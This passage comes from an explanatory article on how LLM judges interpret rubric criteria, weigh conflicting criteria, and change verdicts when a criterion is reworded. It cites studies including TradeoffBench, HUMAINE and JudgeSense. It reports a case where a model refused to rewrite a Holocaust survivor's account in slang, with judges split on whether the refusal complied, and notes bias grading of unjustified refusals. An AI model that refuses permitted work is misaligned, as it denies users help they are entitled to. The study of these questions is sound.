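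"Cultural sensitivity" produced some of the weakest agreement, even though the prompt defined it. The same judge sometimes took the phrase to mean mentioning cultural details and sometimes to mean avoiding stereotypes. One judge rated a loan decision for someone in Mumbai as culturally sensitive partly because it used the right currency symbol. The question may not fit the violent prompts. Most responses to them were refusals, which leave little to assess for cultural sensitivity, but the judges still had to answer yes or no.

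The researchers had no human verdicts to compare with, so the study shows that the judges read the criteria differently but not which judges read them best. Most of the judges were also small or inexpensive models, and newer ones may agree more. Judges usually seem to read "harmless" as meaning that nothing in the text is overtly dangerous. An operator who also means that customers can safely follow the advice should expect some judges to miss that.

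### "Concise" and "complete"

In JudgeProfile, the 21 judges agreed on verbosity in 93% of the comparisons that counted but on conciseness in only 77%. If "concise" just meant "short", the two rates would be about the same. The most likely explanation is that some judges read "concise" as "short" and others as "without waste", at least some of the time. But the word may just be harder to apply, since judges also changed their answers about conciseness more often when the order of the responses changed.

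Judges that read "concise" in different ways could still reward it when choosing a winner. But the 2024 judges gave conciseness almost no weight in their overall scores, and compressing an answer cut its score by more than half. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested, however, marked answers down for padding. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because padding adds words without content, while compressing an answer as far as possible can make it hard to read or remove useful explanation, even when the editor keeps every factual claim. A judge that rewarded plenty of useful content would penalise both.

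The definition of completeness determines what a concise reply may leave out. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, list several definitions used in medical question answering. Some researchers compare a response with a reference answer, and others check that it addresses every part of the patient's question. DeLucia and colleagues call a response incomplete if an omission could lead the patient to make an unsafe decision or delay necessary care. This is close to what the support-desk operator means by a needed step.

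They tested three judges (Llama 3.3-70B, the medically trained OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini) on 540 responses that clinicians had marked for omissions and on 1,281 from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by clinicians. The judges used a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on potential harm, or a checklist for each question. Each judge was scored on how often it would rank a complete response above an incomplete one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores ran from 0.49 to 0.66. To find 90% of the incomplete responses with these judges, a clinic's staff clinicians would still have to read at least 90% of all responses.

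The judge and the clinician often reached the same verdict for different reasons. When both called a response incomplete, they identified the same omission in only 24.6% of cases. Their reasons overlapped in another 45.2% and were entirely different in 30.2%. One response gave advice on lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician wanted a warning against weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge's comment called for advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions, such as preeclampsia, that would rule exercise out. A developer who used the judge's comment to revise the response would have made it longer and still left out the clinician's warning.

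When a judge called a response incomplete but the clinician accepted it, the judge had flagged something useful but inessential in 50% to 81% of cases, depending on the rubric. When a judge passed a response that the clinician called incomplete, it had not mentioned the missing item in 49% to 77% of cases. Adding clinician-graded examples to the prompt made the judges call more responses incomplete but did little to help them identify the ones the clinicians considered incomplete. These judges seem to read "complete" as "includes what a thorough answer on the subject would include", whereas the clinicians were asking what the patient could be harmed by not knowing.

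The study has some weak points. GPT-5 Mini, one of the judges, also decided whether the reasons matched, after the researchers gave it a few hand-labelled examples. For HealthBench, another model applied the clinicians' criteria, so those reference verdicts are only partly the clinicians' own. A different clinician might well have wanted the preeclampsia warning. But results were also near chance on the 540 responses that clinicians marked directly, where no checklist or scale got above 0.56.

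Comparing the judges with one another might not have exposed the problem. In JudgeProfile, judges agreed 91% of the time on which of two answers was more complete, although most of the material was not medical and comparing two answers is easier than assessing one.

A judge can read its criterion correctly and still disagree with human raters because they are applying a different one. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge with trained raters on one-sentence interpretations of what teachers had said in interviews. The judge's "faithfulness" and "correctness" scores differed most clearly from the human ratings when an interpretation went beyond the literal words. But the judge scored whether a sentence stayed grounded in the transcript, while the raters scored whether it captured what the speaker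 meant, so at least some of the difference came from the wording of the criteria.

### When several readings are legitimate

The support-desk operator can say which reading of "concise" is right, but nobody may have that authority for words such as "biased" or "hateful". Gur-Arieh and colleagues are mainly concerned with such words in their work on ambiguity collapse. They acknowledge that people and institutions also constantly settle on one of several legitimate meanings. They think it is different when a model does it, because the model applies the same reading to a great many cases at once, users tend to treat the output as the final answer, and there is usually no named decision-maker to question and no route of appeal. A court that decides what a disputed word means has to give reasons, which a later court can reject.

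Gur-Arieh and colleagues take their main example of a judge from OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles each, and had GPT-5 thinking grade the answers for five kinds of bias. One is asymmetric coverage, which means favouring one side where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Another is refusing a political question without a "valid justification". Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that political traditions disagree about which viewpoints are legitimate and what justifies a refusal. If only a small party supports a proposal, the judge has to decide whether a balanced answer must mention it, because the rubric doesn't specify this.

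OpenAI did more to define its terms than most authors do. It tied "valid justification" to the Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave. It also wrote reference answers to illustrate objectivity, and checked the grader's scores against those answers as it revised the definitions. Even so, the grader gave the reference answers bias scores above zero. OpenAI describes the rubric as strict, but the scores could also reflect a small gap between what OpenAI meant by objectivity and how the grader read it. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models tested. If it tends to treat certain positions as legitimate, that tendency could shape both its answers and its grades, and the scores would not reveal it.

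In an appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude and GPT-5 graded whether models had been even-handed between opposing political requests, using 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response sounded neutral and helpful but never engaged with the request, or in which one side got a clearer and better-supported argument. Claude failed such pairs. Anthropic suggests that the two judges weigh parts of the grading prompt differently. The scoring methods weren't fully comparable, which could explain some borderline cases, but the judges seem to have read "even-handed" differently in these examples, with Claude requiring equal effort and GPT-5 accepting equal politeness.

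One objection is that a judge has to choose some reading to do its job. The support desk needs one of two replies, and a judge that always answered "it depends what you mean by concise" would be useless. Gur-Arieh and colleagues concede that models must often pick a single interpretation to be useful, and say the collapse is worrying only when it causes one of the harms they describe.

That reply seems right for a word like "concise", where one operator decides what the word means and can check and correct the verdicts. It is weaker where the judge's reading affects people who had no say in the criterion. A moderation judge has to decide whether a post is hateful, but its operator can still disclose that the post was a borderline case and let the person who wrote it appeal.

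Gur-Arieh and colleagues go further and argue that agreement between judges can make matters worse. They cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which several models applied the rules of Anthropic's constitution, a list of principles for training its models. In 85% of the scenarios, the models disagreed about what benefits humanity. He and colleagues want to remove such disagreement by tightening the rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that the disagreement at least shows that a choice exists, which identical verdicts would hide. Both can be right, because an operator who needs predictable verdicts has reason to tighten a rule, and the people it affects have reason to ask who chose the reading. Either way, someone first has to find out how the judge reads the rule.

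### Estimating the effective objective

The support-desk operator can test two readings of "concise" by building pairs of replies that differ only in the feature at issue. The operator takes replies that are already right, edits each by hand, and works out in advance which version a judge would choose under each reading.

| The good reply against… | If "concise" means "short" | If it means "everything needed and nothing else" |
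|---|---|---|
| the same reply with padding | Good reply | Good reply |
| the same reply with a needed step removed | Reply without the step | Good reply |
| a reply of equal length with a pleasantry in place of the step | No preference | Good reply |

The pairs with a missing step can show which of the two readings the judge uses, but padding, probably the edit most people would try first, can't. The operator should show each pair in both orders, to cancel position bias, and run the pairs without the criterion, to see what the judge already prefers. Somebody also has to read the edited replies to check that nothing else changed. When Feuer and colleagues had a model compress answers for their 2024 test, the edit could also have changed the tone or layout, and the judge might have reacted to that.

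Edited pairs show which way the judge leans on one feature. Real replies differ in several respects at once, so the operator also needs to know how much each feature counts. Cao and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options. For a pair of replies A and B:

Pr(judge picks A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each d is the difference between A and B on one feature, and each w is the weight that best fits the judge's past verdicts. The constant b accounts for any general lean towards A. The weights estimate the part of the effective objective that the chosen features capture.

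Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operator fits this to a few hundred verdicts and gets a weight of 0.8 for every ten words a reply saves and 1.5 for including a needed step that the other reply lacks. If leaving out the step saves 12 words, the sum is 0.96 − 1.5 = −0.54, and the judge picks the truncated reply 37% of the time. If it saves 25 words, the sum is 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the judge picks it 62% of the time. The judge favors the truncated reply once the omission saves more than about 19 words. An operator who meant that no saving in length could justify a missing step now knows that the judge reads the criterion differently, and roughly when this will cause trouble.

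Where possible, the operator should count the words and check the steps without using the judge, since a judge's scores on separate criteria may partly reflect its overall impression. Including the edited pairs in the data also helps, because length and completeness tend to rise together in ordinary replies, and a regression can't separate the effects of two features that always vary together.

With all 87 attributes, Cao and colleagues' model predicted the judges' choices about 82% of the time. The other 18% or so could reflect chance, unmeasured features, or weights that change with the question. Cao and colleagues also caution that the weights describe how a judge behaves, not how it computes a verdict.

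The data should come from the operator's own task, because a rule about length can transfer badly from one dataset to another. In Nectar, one of the datasets in JudgeProfile, the answer that judges found more verbose was the preferred one 79% of the time. In another, PPE Best-of-K, the figure was only 27%. These preferences came from the datasets' own labels, not from the judges.

An operator who can estimate the weights can also replace them. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's readings of the attributes and fitted new weights to the preferences recorded in each dataset. Average agreement with those preferences on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. In a test on three of the datasets, most of the gain came from the first 128 to 256 labelled pairs.

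They also tried the more familiar approach of naming the six most important attributes in a rubric and letting the judge combine them. This raised four judges' agreement with the recorded preferences by 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points. Setting the weights on those attributes directly worked better for three of the judges and equally well for the fourth. For Qwen3.5-4B, the rubric improved agreement but moved the judge's estimated weights further from those that best explained the preferences. An operator who checked only the verdicts would have missed this change in what the judge rewarded.

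## Saying which criterion wins when two conflict

When criteria favour different replies, a judge has to decide how much each criterion counts. It may have to go beyond the rubric to do this, even if it reads every criterion exactly as its author meant.

### Clear criteria and no winner

Pan and colleagues illustrate this with someone who asks how to get to campus. Response A suggests walking or taking the bus, and adds that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Response B makes one short recommendation. The rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria, and the scores are hard to dispute.

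| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Both weightings, and any between them, are consistent with the rubric. Under the first, A scores 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 and B scores 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. Under the second, B wins by 0.70 to 0.30. With equal weights they tie. The rubric doesn't specify whether information matters more than brevity and a firm recommendation, so a judge that picks A has assumed that it does, and a judge that picks B has assumed that it matters less.

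When two criteria conflict and a judge picks a winner without stating the trade-off it used, Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion. The term describes the judge's output, not its reasoning or intent. Operators can easily miss it because the verdict may match the one they would have given.

Scoring each criterion better would not settle which response should win when criteria conflict. Pan and colleagues found 23 pairs of chatbot responses where the criteria conflicted but four human raters agreed on which response was more helpful, which was more truthful and which was more harmless. The raters still split over which response was better overall in seven of those pairs. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in language-model judges. When two judges agreed on at least 20 attributes and clearly disagreed on none, they still chose different winners in 14.5% of cases.

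### When a verdict has support

Pan and colleagues propose a formal test, which they adapt from decision analysis. For each criterion k, let x_k be A's score minus B's, so that a positive number favours A. Let W be the set of all weightings the author permits. The gap between the two responses then lies somewhere between a lower and an upper limit:

L = the smallest value of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_K x_K for any weighting w in W

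U = the largest value of the same sum for any weighting w in W

A verdict has specification support when every permitted weighting favours the response it picks, which means L > 0 for a verdict for A and U < 0 for a verdict for B. In the campus example the interval runs from −0.40 to +0.40, so neither verdict has support. Neither has support if the interval only touches zero, because at least one permitted weighting then produces a tie.

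If the author has said nothing about weights, Pan and colleagues fall back on the strict Pareto rule:

- A wins if x_k ≥ 0 for every criterion and x_k > 0 for at least one.
- B wins if x_k ≤ 0 for every criterion and x_k < 0 for at least one.
- Otherwise there is no winner.

Under this rule, which they applied to the human raters' scores, a response wins only if it scores higher on at least one criterion and lower on none. Such a response also wins under any weighting that gives every criterion a positive weight, however small.

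Suppose the support desk's rubric has two criteria, "includes every needed step" and "uses at most 40 words". The full reply passes only the first and the truncated reply only the second, so neither wins under the Pareto rule. If the operator adds that completeness carries at least 60% of the weight, the full reply wins by between 0.20 and 1.00, so the operator doesn't need to choose an exact weight.

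### Conflicts in real sets of principles

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often principles conflict. GPT-4o judged which of two responses better followed each of 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. In two widely used safety datasets, at least two principles favoured different responses in 15% to 20% of pairs.

The datasets' human annotators had still chosen a winner in those pairs, and their choices imply a ranking of the principles. In one dataset they usually sided with rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and seldom with helpfulness or obedience, although no principle won every time. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered about 35% of the pairs of principles differently from those annotators, and DeepSeek-V3 about half. On the other dataset, the models differed from the annotators on 16% to 25% of the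 pairs. These are older models, and all the figures depend on how GPT-4o interpreted each principle.

A long published specification can contain conflicts too. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated requests that force a choice between two values. They then gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro OpenAI's full Model Spec and asked whether OpenAI models' responses complied with it. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict 68% to 77% of the time, and agreement corrected for chance was 0.42.

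In one case, a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini judged that the refusal complied with the spec, citing a provision that lets the assistant push back when a request conflicts with the user's interests. Claude judged it a violation, citing an exception that lets users transform text they supply. The spec contains both provisions. Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to produce such conflicts, so their results don't measure how often ordinary requests do.

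### What judges do when a rule forbids choosing

It is hard to tell from ordinary responses whether a judge has misread a criterion or invented a trade-off. Pan and colleagues built the benchmark TradeoffBench to separate the two. A program writes short answers to simple problems, such as sums and unit conversions, and checks each against five pass-or-fail criteria. The answer must be correct, include two supporting facts, follow a format, stay within a word limit and contain a required word.

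The main test has 4,200 pairs of answers. In 2,566 of them one answer wins under the Pareto rule, in 289 the answers are equal on every criterion, and in 1,345 the criteria conflict. In one conflicting pair, the question is whether 66 or 11 is larger, and both answers say 66. One includes both supporting facts but exceeds the word limit with filler, while the other stays within the limit but leaves out a fact.

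In the main test, the judges saw only a list of whether each criterion favoured answer A, favoured answer B or was the same for both. They did not see the answers themselves. The prompt stated the Pareto rule and told judges to label every conflict "underdetermined". It banned weights, priorities and majority voting.

Pan and colleagues had six open-weight models answer without first writing out their reasoning. All six answered correctly on every pair that had a winner and every pair that was equal. On the 1,345 conflicts, they named a winner anyway, from 9% of the time (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B).

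Much of this was position bias. When Pan and colleagues swapped the two answers, GLM picked whichever came first in 766 of the 1,345 pairs. Only 577 choices, spread over five of the models, went to the same answer in both orders. All 577 followed the majority rule that the prompt had banned, favouring the answer that won more criteria. When the criteria split evenly, no model made a stable choice. The 577 choices cover only 282 different pairs, because the models often erred on the same ones.

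The lists did not name the criteria, so a judge that would have put correctness first could not, and counting was almost the only way to make a trade-off. The result shows what these models do when they have nothing else to go by, which may differ from what they do with a real reply. In a separate test, the same models read the answers themselves under an ordinary prompt that asked which was better overall and allowed a tie. On a subset of 849 conflicts, they named a winner at least 96% of the time. That prompt did not forbid naming a winner, and it is much closer to what most operators write.

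Letting the majority of criteria decide gives every criterion the same weight, so it isn't a neutral default. *Not All Criteria Matter* gives an example in which one answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France and another names the wrong city. Under equal weights, the wrong answer wins because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem because they count the same quality several times. If the support-desk operator splits "friendly" into a greeting, a thank-you and a sign-off, the three together can outweigh a missing step, even though the operator never decided that friendliness mattered more.

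### What reasoning changes

Pan and colleagues then gave three models every possible combination of results on the five criteria, with reasoning switched off and on. The models named a winner in 2,075 of 9,720 judgements on conflicts with reasoning off, and in only 2 with it on. In one of those 2, the judge noted that the criteria were split four to one and then followed the majority.

Reasoning therefore nearly eliminated failures to apply a stated rule, at least on bare lists of results, but it can't supply a rule that the author left out. Pan and colleagues tested this with GPT-6.1-sol, a more capable model, which read the actual answers in 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. With the Pareto rule in the prompt, it named a winner in none of the 400 cases. They then removed the rule and asked the judge to assess the answers on each criterion and give an overall verdict, with the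 option to explain the verdict or answer "underdetermined". It named a winner in 176 of the 400 cases, even though its assessments showed a conflict every time.

The judge was much more likely to name a winner when one answer had won more criteria:

| Criteria won by each answer | Cases | Judge named a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 148 | 5% |
| 2 and 2 | 24 | 8% |
| 2 and 1 | 156 | 66% |
| 3 and 2 | 6 | 83% |
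| 3 and 1 | 42 | 83% |
| 4 and 1 | 24 | 96% |

Whenever one answer met more criteria than the other and the judge named a winner, it chose the answer that met more. The six other models had only lists, but GPT-6.1-sol also had information about which criterion was correctness and which was merely the required word, so missing information doesn't explain the pattern.

In 119 of the 176 verdicts, the judge gave no premise for its choice. In 52 it stated one, usually that the winner met more criteria, and in 5 the wording was ambiguous. The prompt allowed an explanation but did not require one, so some verdicts may lack a premise only because the judge kept them short. An operator who wants the premise can ask for it in the prompt.

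It is uncertain how far these results carry over to ordinary replies. TradeoffBench is made of artificial tasks, and a required word matters less to most people than a correct sum. The number of conflicts was also a design choice, so the study's rates don't estimate how often a deployed judge fills in a trade-off. When GPT-6.1-sol judged real chatbot responses without a trade-off rule, it named a winner in 36 of the 37 conflicts it reported and stated its premise in 29, though this is a small sample.

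An explicit rule also doesn't help when the judge doesn't see the conflict. Pan and colleagues gave four reasoning judges the Pareto rule and had them make their own assessments on each criterion for the 23 pairs where four raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgements and Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46. Each time, the judge had applied the rule correctly to its own assessments, which rated one response better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The gap was in how the judges read the individual criteria, so no statement about trade-offs would have closed it.

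### Declaring a trade-off and what it costs

The operator often needs a single winner, since the support desk can't send a customer two replies. Pan and colleagues accept this, but they want the operator to declare the extra premise so that others can see which verdicts depend on it. The operator can fix an exact weight for each criterion or give a range of weights, which is a weaker commitment.

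They measured the loss from using a declared range on HUMAINE, a dataset collected from 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom for *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). Participants talked to two chatbots and said which was better on task performance, communication style, conversational flow, and trust, ethics and safety. They also chose an overall winner. No language-model judge was involved, so the test covers only the rule for combining scores.

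Under the strict Pareto rule, 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons had a winner. Pan and colleagues then required each of the four criteria to carry between 20% and 40% of the weight. This settles every case in which three criteria favour one chatbot and the fourth favours the other, because the lone criterion can carry at most 40% of the weight and the other three carry at least 60%. If two criteria oppose one and the fourth is tied, the case remains undecided, because the lone criterion can carry 40% and the opposing two 20% each.

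| Comparisons | Share of all comparisons | Disagreement with the participant's overall choice |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the Pareto rule | 78.0% | 0.9% |
| Added by the declared range | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| All decided | 80.5% | 1.0% |

The declared range settled 756 more comparisons, but with about four times the disagreement rate of the others. That increase seems modest, but the combined rate of 1.0% almost hides it. An operator who will tolerate 2.5% disagreement would approve the policy as a whole without noticing that the rate for the added verdicts exceeds that limit. The statistical bounds also assume that the comparisons are independent. Participants could take part more than once, and the data do not identify them, so the bounds may understate the uncertainty.

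A range of weights can also protect one criterion from being outvoted. In a second version, Pan and colleagues allowed trust, ethics and safety to carry up to 55% of the weight. The rule then gives no verdict when that criterion alone opposes the other three, because the three together could weigh less than it does (0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10). This withheld 238 of the 756 added verdicts. The counts imply that, in the withheld cases where participants chose a winner, they sided with safety against the other three about 6% of the time, compared with about 3% for a lone criterion of another kind. So they gave safety somewhat more weight than the other criteria, but still usually sided with the three. An operator may be right to adopt the protective range, but would be acting on their own values and couldn't justify it as what these users preferred.

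Authors who find even a range hard to write down can instead judge a few conflicting pairs. Each choice rules out the weightings that would have reversed it. For example, an operator who picks the full reply over the truncated one has given completeness more weight than concision. Pan and colleagues tried this on the recorded choices of 80 raters, using at most four conflicts from each. The method settled another 2.3% of comparisons, but 15% of the added verdicts contradicted the rater's own overall choice. Raising the limit to eight conflicts settled slightly fewer comparisons. At that error rate, the method looks more useful for starting a discussion with the author than for setting weights automatically.

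A person can review the comparisons that remain open. In HUMAINE, an equal-weight score would have decided 2,222 comparisons that the declared range left open. These comparisons made up 8% of that score's verdicts but contained 54% of its errors, so an operator with limited review time could sensibly start with them. A model trained on earlier labels found errors about equally well, but it needed those labels.

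### Requirements that nothing can offset

The interval test is additive, so enough of one quality can make up for a lack of another. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that vetoes and strict priorities need separate rules. The support-desk operator wants a veto or a strict priority, because no reduction in length should excuse a missing step.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has the rubric's author mark some criteria as essential, and the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 1. A response gets zero overall if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it only partly satisfies two or more of them. Otherwise it gets the usual weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes grouping criteria so that a response earns credit only if it meets all of them. The support desk could write its rule as "A reply must include every needed step. Among replies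 that do, prefer the shorter one."

Gates have drawbacks. Two responses that fail an essential criterion both score zero, so their scores don't show which is worse. Strong results elsewhere also can't compensate for a judge's mistake on that criterion, so a gate is a poor choice for a criterion the judge reads badly, such as completeness in the medical studies. If an author marks many criteria as essential, few responses will pass.

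### Declared weights and effective weights

Some systems deliberately leave the trade-off to a model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares a weighted sum with "implicit aggregation", in which the judge receives all the criteria, labelled by importance, and returns one overall score. Implicit aggregation saves the author from tuning weights, but it leaves no record of how the judge resolved a conflict. *Not All Criteria Matter* has a model compare the criteria two at a time, asks it to reconsider if the comparisons contradict one another, and calculates weights from the results. The operator can read and change these weights before the judge scores anything.

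Even weights the author chose may not have the intended effect. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for responses that really satisfy it minus its average for responses that don't. The criterion's effective weight is its declared weight multiplied by this gain. With pass-or-fail verdicts, a perfect judge has a gain of 1 on every criterion. Mistral-7B's gain averaged 0.71 on one labelled dataset and varied widely between criteria.

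Suppose the support-desk operator gives completeness a weight of 0.6 and concision 0.4. Suppose also that the judge, when scoring completeness, passes 70% of complete replies and 30% of incomplete ones, a gain (the difference between the two pass rates) of 0.4. When scoring concision, it passes 95% of concise replies and 5% of wordy ones, a gain of 0.9. Multiplying each weight by its gain gives effective weights of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for completeness and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for concision. On average, the judge's scores favour concision, the reverse of what the operator declared.

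Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain usually made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it using the true labels. With Mistral-7B's unrounded scores, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the random error in that criterion's scores. If the judge can barely tell complete replies from incomplete ones, rescaling won't improve its ability to do so.

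Better weights may also do little for a judge's overall accuracy. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the verdict on each fixed and changed only how the verdicts were combined. No method was consistently better, and the one gain it singles out was 0.27 percentage points. *Not All Criteria Matter*, however, reports that its weights beat equal ones on all six of its benchmarks. The two papers used different rubrics and judges, which may explain the difference. Positive weights can change the winner only when criteria conflict, and in HUMAINE the Pareto rule had already settled 78% of comparisons. To find out whether a declared trade-off works, an operator should therefore test it only on comparisons where criteria conflict.

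## Testing whether rewording a criterion changes the verdicts

An operator who has settled on a criterion and its trade-offs still doesn't know whether the judge's verdicts depend too much or too little on the criterion's wording. The verdicts should stay the same if the support-desk operator changes "prefer the more concise reply" to "choose whichever reply is more concise", but reverse if the operator changes "more concise" to "less concise".

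Both failures leave the operator mistaken about what the judge actually rewards. If verdicts change with the wording, an edit meant to tidy the grammar can change which replies win, and nobody rechecks the results because nobody thinks the standard has changed. If verdicts don't change with the meaning, the operator can tighten a rule and wrongly assume that the judge now enforces it. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) point out in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* that a judge that ignored the criterion altogether would pass any test of rewording, so the operator has to test for both failures.

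### Same meaning, different words

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested rewording on 25 judges. Its benchmark has 880 items from four tasks that people had already labelled: deciding whether a statement is correct, rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, picking the more relevant of two passages, and picking the better of two responses. Each item comes with two instructions that differ only in wording, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

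The basic score is the share of items on which a judge gives the same verdict under both wordings. A judge may also disagree with itself when nothing has changed, so Bellibatlu and colleagues sent one of the instructions again and subtracted:

ΔJSS = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between identical repeats

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave a summary the same coherence rating 79.2% of the time across wordings and 99.8% of the time when the same prompt was repeated. Its ΔJSS is 0.792 − 0.998 = −0.206, so rewording changed about a fifth of its ratings beyond those that would have changed by chance. The score doesn't use the human labels, so a judge that is wrong in the same way under both wordings gets a perfect score.

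| Task | Average ΔJSS |
|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | −0.181 |
| Correctness of a statement | −0.057 |
| Better of two responses | −0.045 |
| More relevant of two passages | −0.034 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a loss of less than 0.02 as too small to matter. After they accounted for the fact that models from one developer probably share weaknesses, only the losses for coherence and correctness were clearly above 0.02.

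Coherence was also the only task with a five-point scale, which gives a rewording more chances to shift the answer. Merging the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) reduced the loss to 0.074. But a judge's confidence in a "yes" can drop a lot without changing the verdict, so the smaller loss doesn't make yes-or-no verdicts safer.

Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout were the least stable judges on coherence, losing 0.332 and 0.330. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost only 0.062 and was the most stable overall. Size was a poor predictor of stability, since the largest of three Qwen3 models was no more consistent than the others.

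A small loss of agreement can be misleading when a judge is already erratic. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only 0.054 on coherence, apparently much better than Haiku. But it repeated its own rating just 67.0% of the time on identical input, which left it little agreement to lose, and it matched across wordings only 61.6% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret a result if repeat agreement is below 0.90. The software used to run a judge can also add noise. When they ran Haiku through an agent harness, which sent the items in batches and hid the randomness setting, its repeat agreement on coherence fell to 0.684 and the measured loss shrank to 0.124. The loss shrank because the extra noise masked some of the effect of rewording, not because Haiku had become less sensitive to it.

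JudgeSense includes no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the paired instructions call for the same judgement. Most of the instructions keep the criterion's key word. For example, all five coherence instructions contain "coherence" or "coherent". The results therefore mainly concern changes to the wording around the criterion, and JudgeSense barely tests changes to the key word itself, such as replacing "concise" with "succinct".

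Weng and colleagues changed more of the text and checked more carefully that its meaning stayed the same. Their judges read a record of what an AI agent did and a written safety policy, then decided whether the agent had acted safely. The researchers rewrote the policy by rearranging its sentences, swapping in synonyms ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), or moving its exceptions to a section at the front, none of which should affect the verdict. Three annotators had to agree that a rewrite preserved the policy's force, scope, exceptions and thresholds. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of verdicts that changed after a rewrite, minus the percentage that changed when the judges were rerun on identical text.

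| Judge | Sentences rearranged | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | Changed on repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 6.3 |

Swapping in synonyms changed the fewest verdicts for all five judges. Moving the exceptions changed more, perhaps because it changes which rule the judge reads first. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model, changed no more verdicts after a rewrite than when the original wording was run again. Weng and colleagues still call it fragile, because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. But changes scattered at random would put about 30% there, since half the cases in their main sample were clear and three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent.

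Different judges rarely changed their verdicts on the same cases, and their ranking by sensitivity to rewording depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four smaller judges under the first policy and the most sensitive under a second. Operators therefore can't use a published stability score to predict how a judge will treat their own criterion.

### Which criteria judges measure consistently

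In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) examined individual criteria. They used item response theory, which was developed in educational testing to separate a pupil's ability from the properties of the exam questions, to separate the quality of a text or image from the effects of the prompt. They gave seven judges four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms.

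For each version, they calculated V, the average spread in estimated quality among items that received the same score. They then calculated two figures:

C_V = standard deviation of V across the versions / mean of V

ρ = variance of the quality estimates / (that variance + average uncertainty of the estimates)

A low C_V means small edits to the prompt hardly affect how precisely the scores sort the items. A high ρ means the estimates mostly reflect real differences in quality. Choi and colleagues accept a C_V up to 0.10 and a ρ of at least 0.70.

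No judge met both standards on every criterion. The four summary criteria (relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence) were the steadiest group, but only 9 of their 28 combinations of judge and criterion passed. No combination passed on the image criteria, where C_V ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. The least reliable criterion was whether a chat reply is understandable, with ρ between 0.34 and 0.53 for all seven judges.

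"Verbosity", the criterion closest to the support desk's "concise", had a C_V of 0.04 with GPT-4o and 0.74 with Qwen3-235B. For "helpfulness", the values were 0.08 and 0.37. So whether a criterion is stable depends on the judge. These judges are now old, and newer ones may do better.

C_V would also hardly change if a typo made a judge take one point off every text, because texts that shared a score before would still share one. Many of them might now fall below a pass mark, though.

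Choi and colleagues also tried wider scales for three of the chat criteria. Moving from three points to five raised ρ to at least 0.90 for all the judges, while seven points brought no consistent further gain. Together with the JudgeSense result, this suggests that a coarse scale hides some of the change in verdicts caused by rewording but also distinguishes less well between good and bad outputs.

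### Same words, opposite meaning

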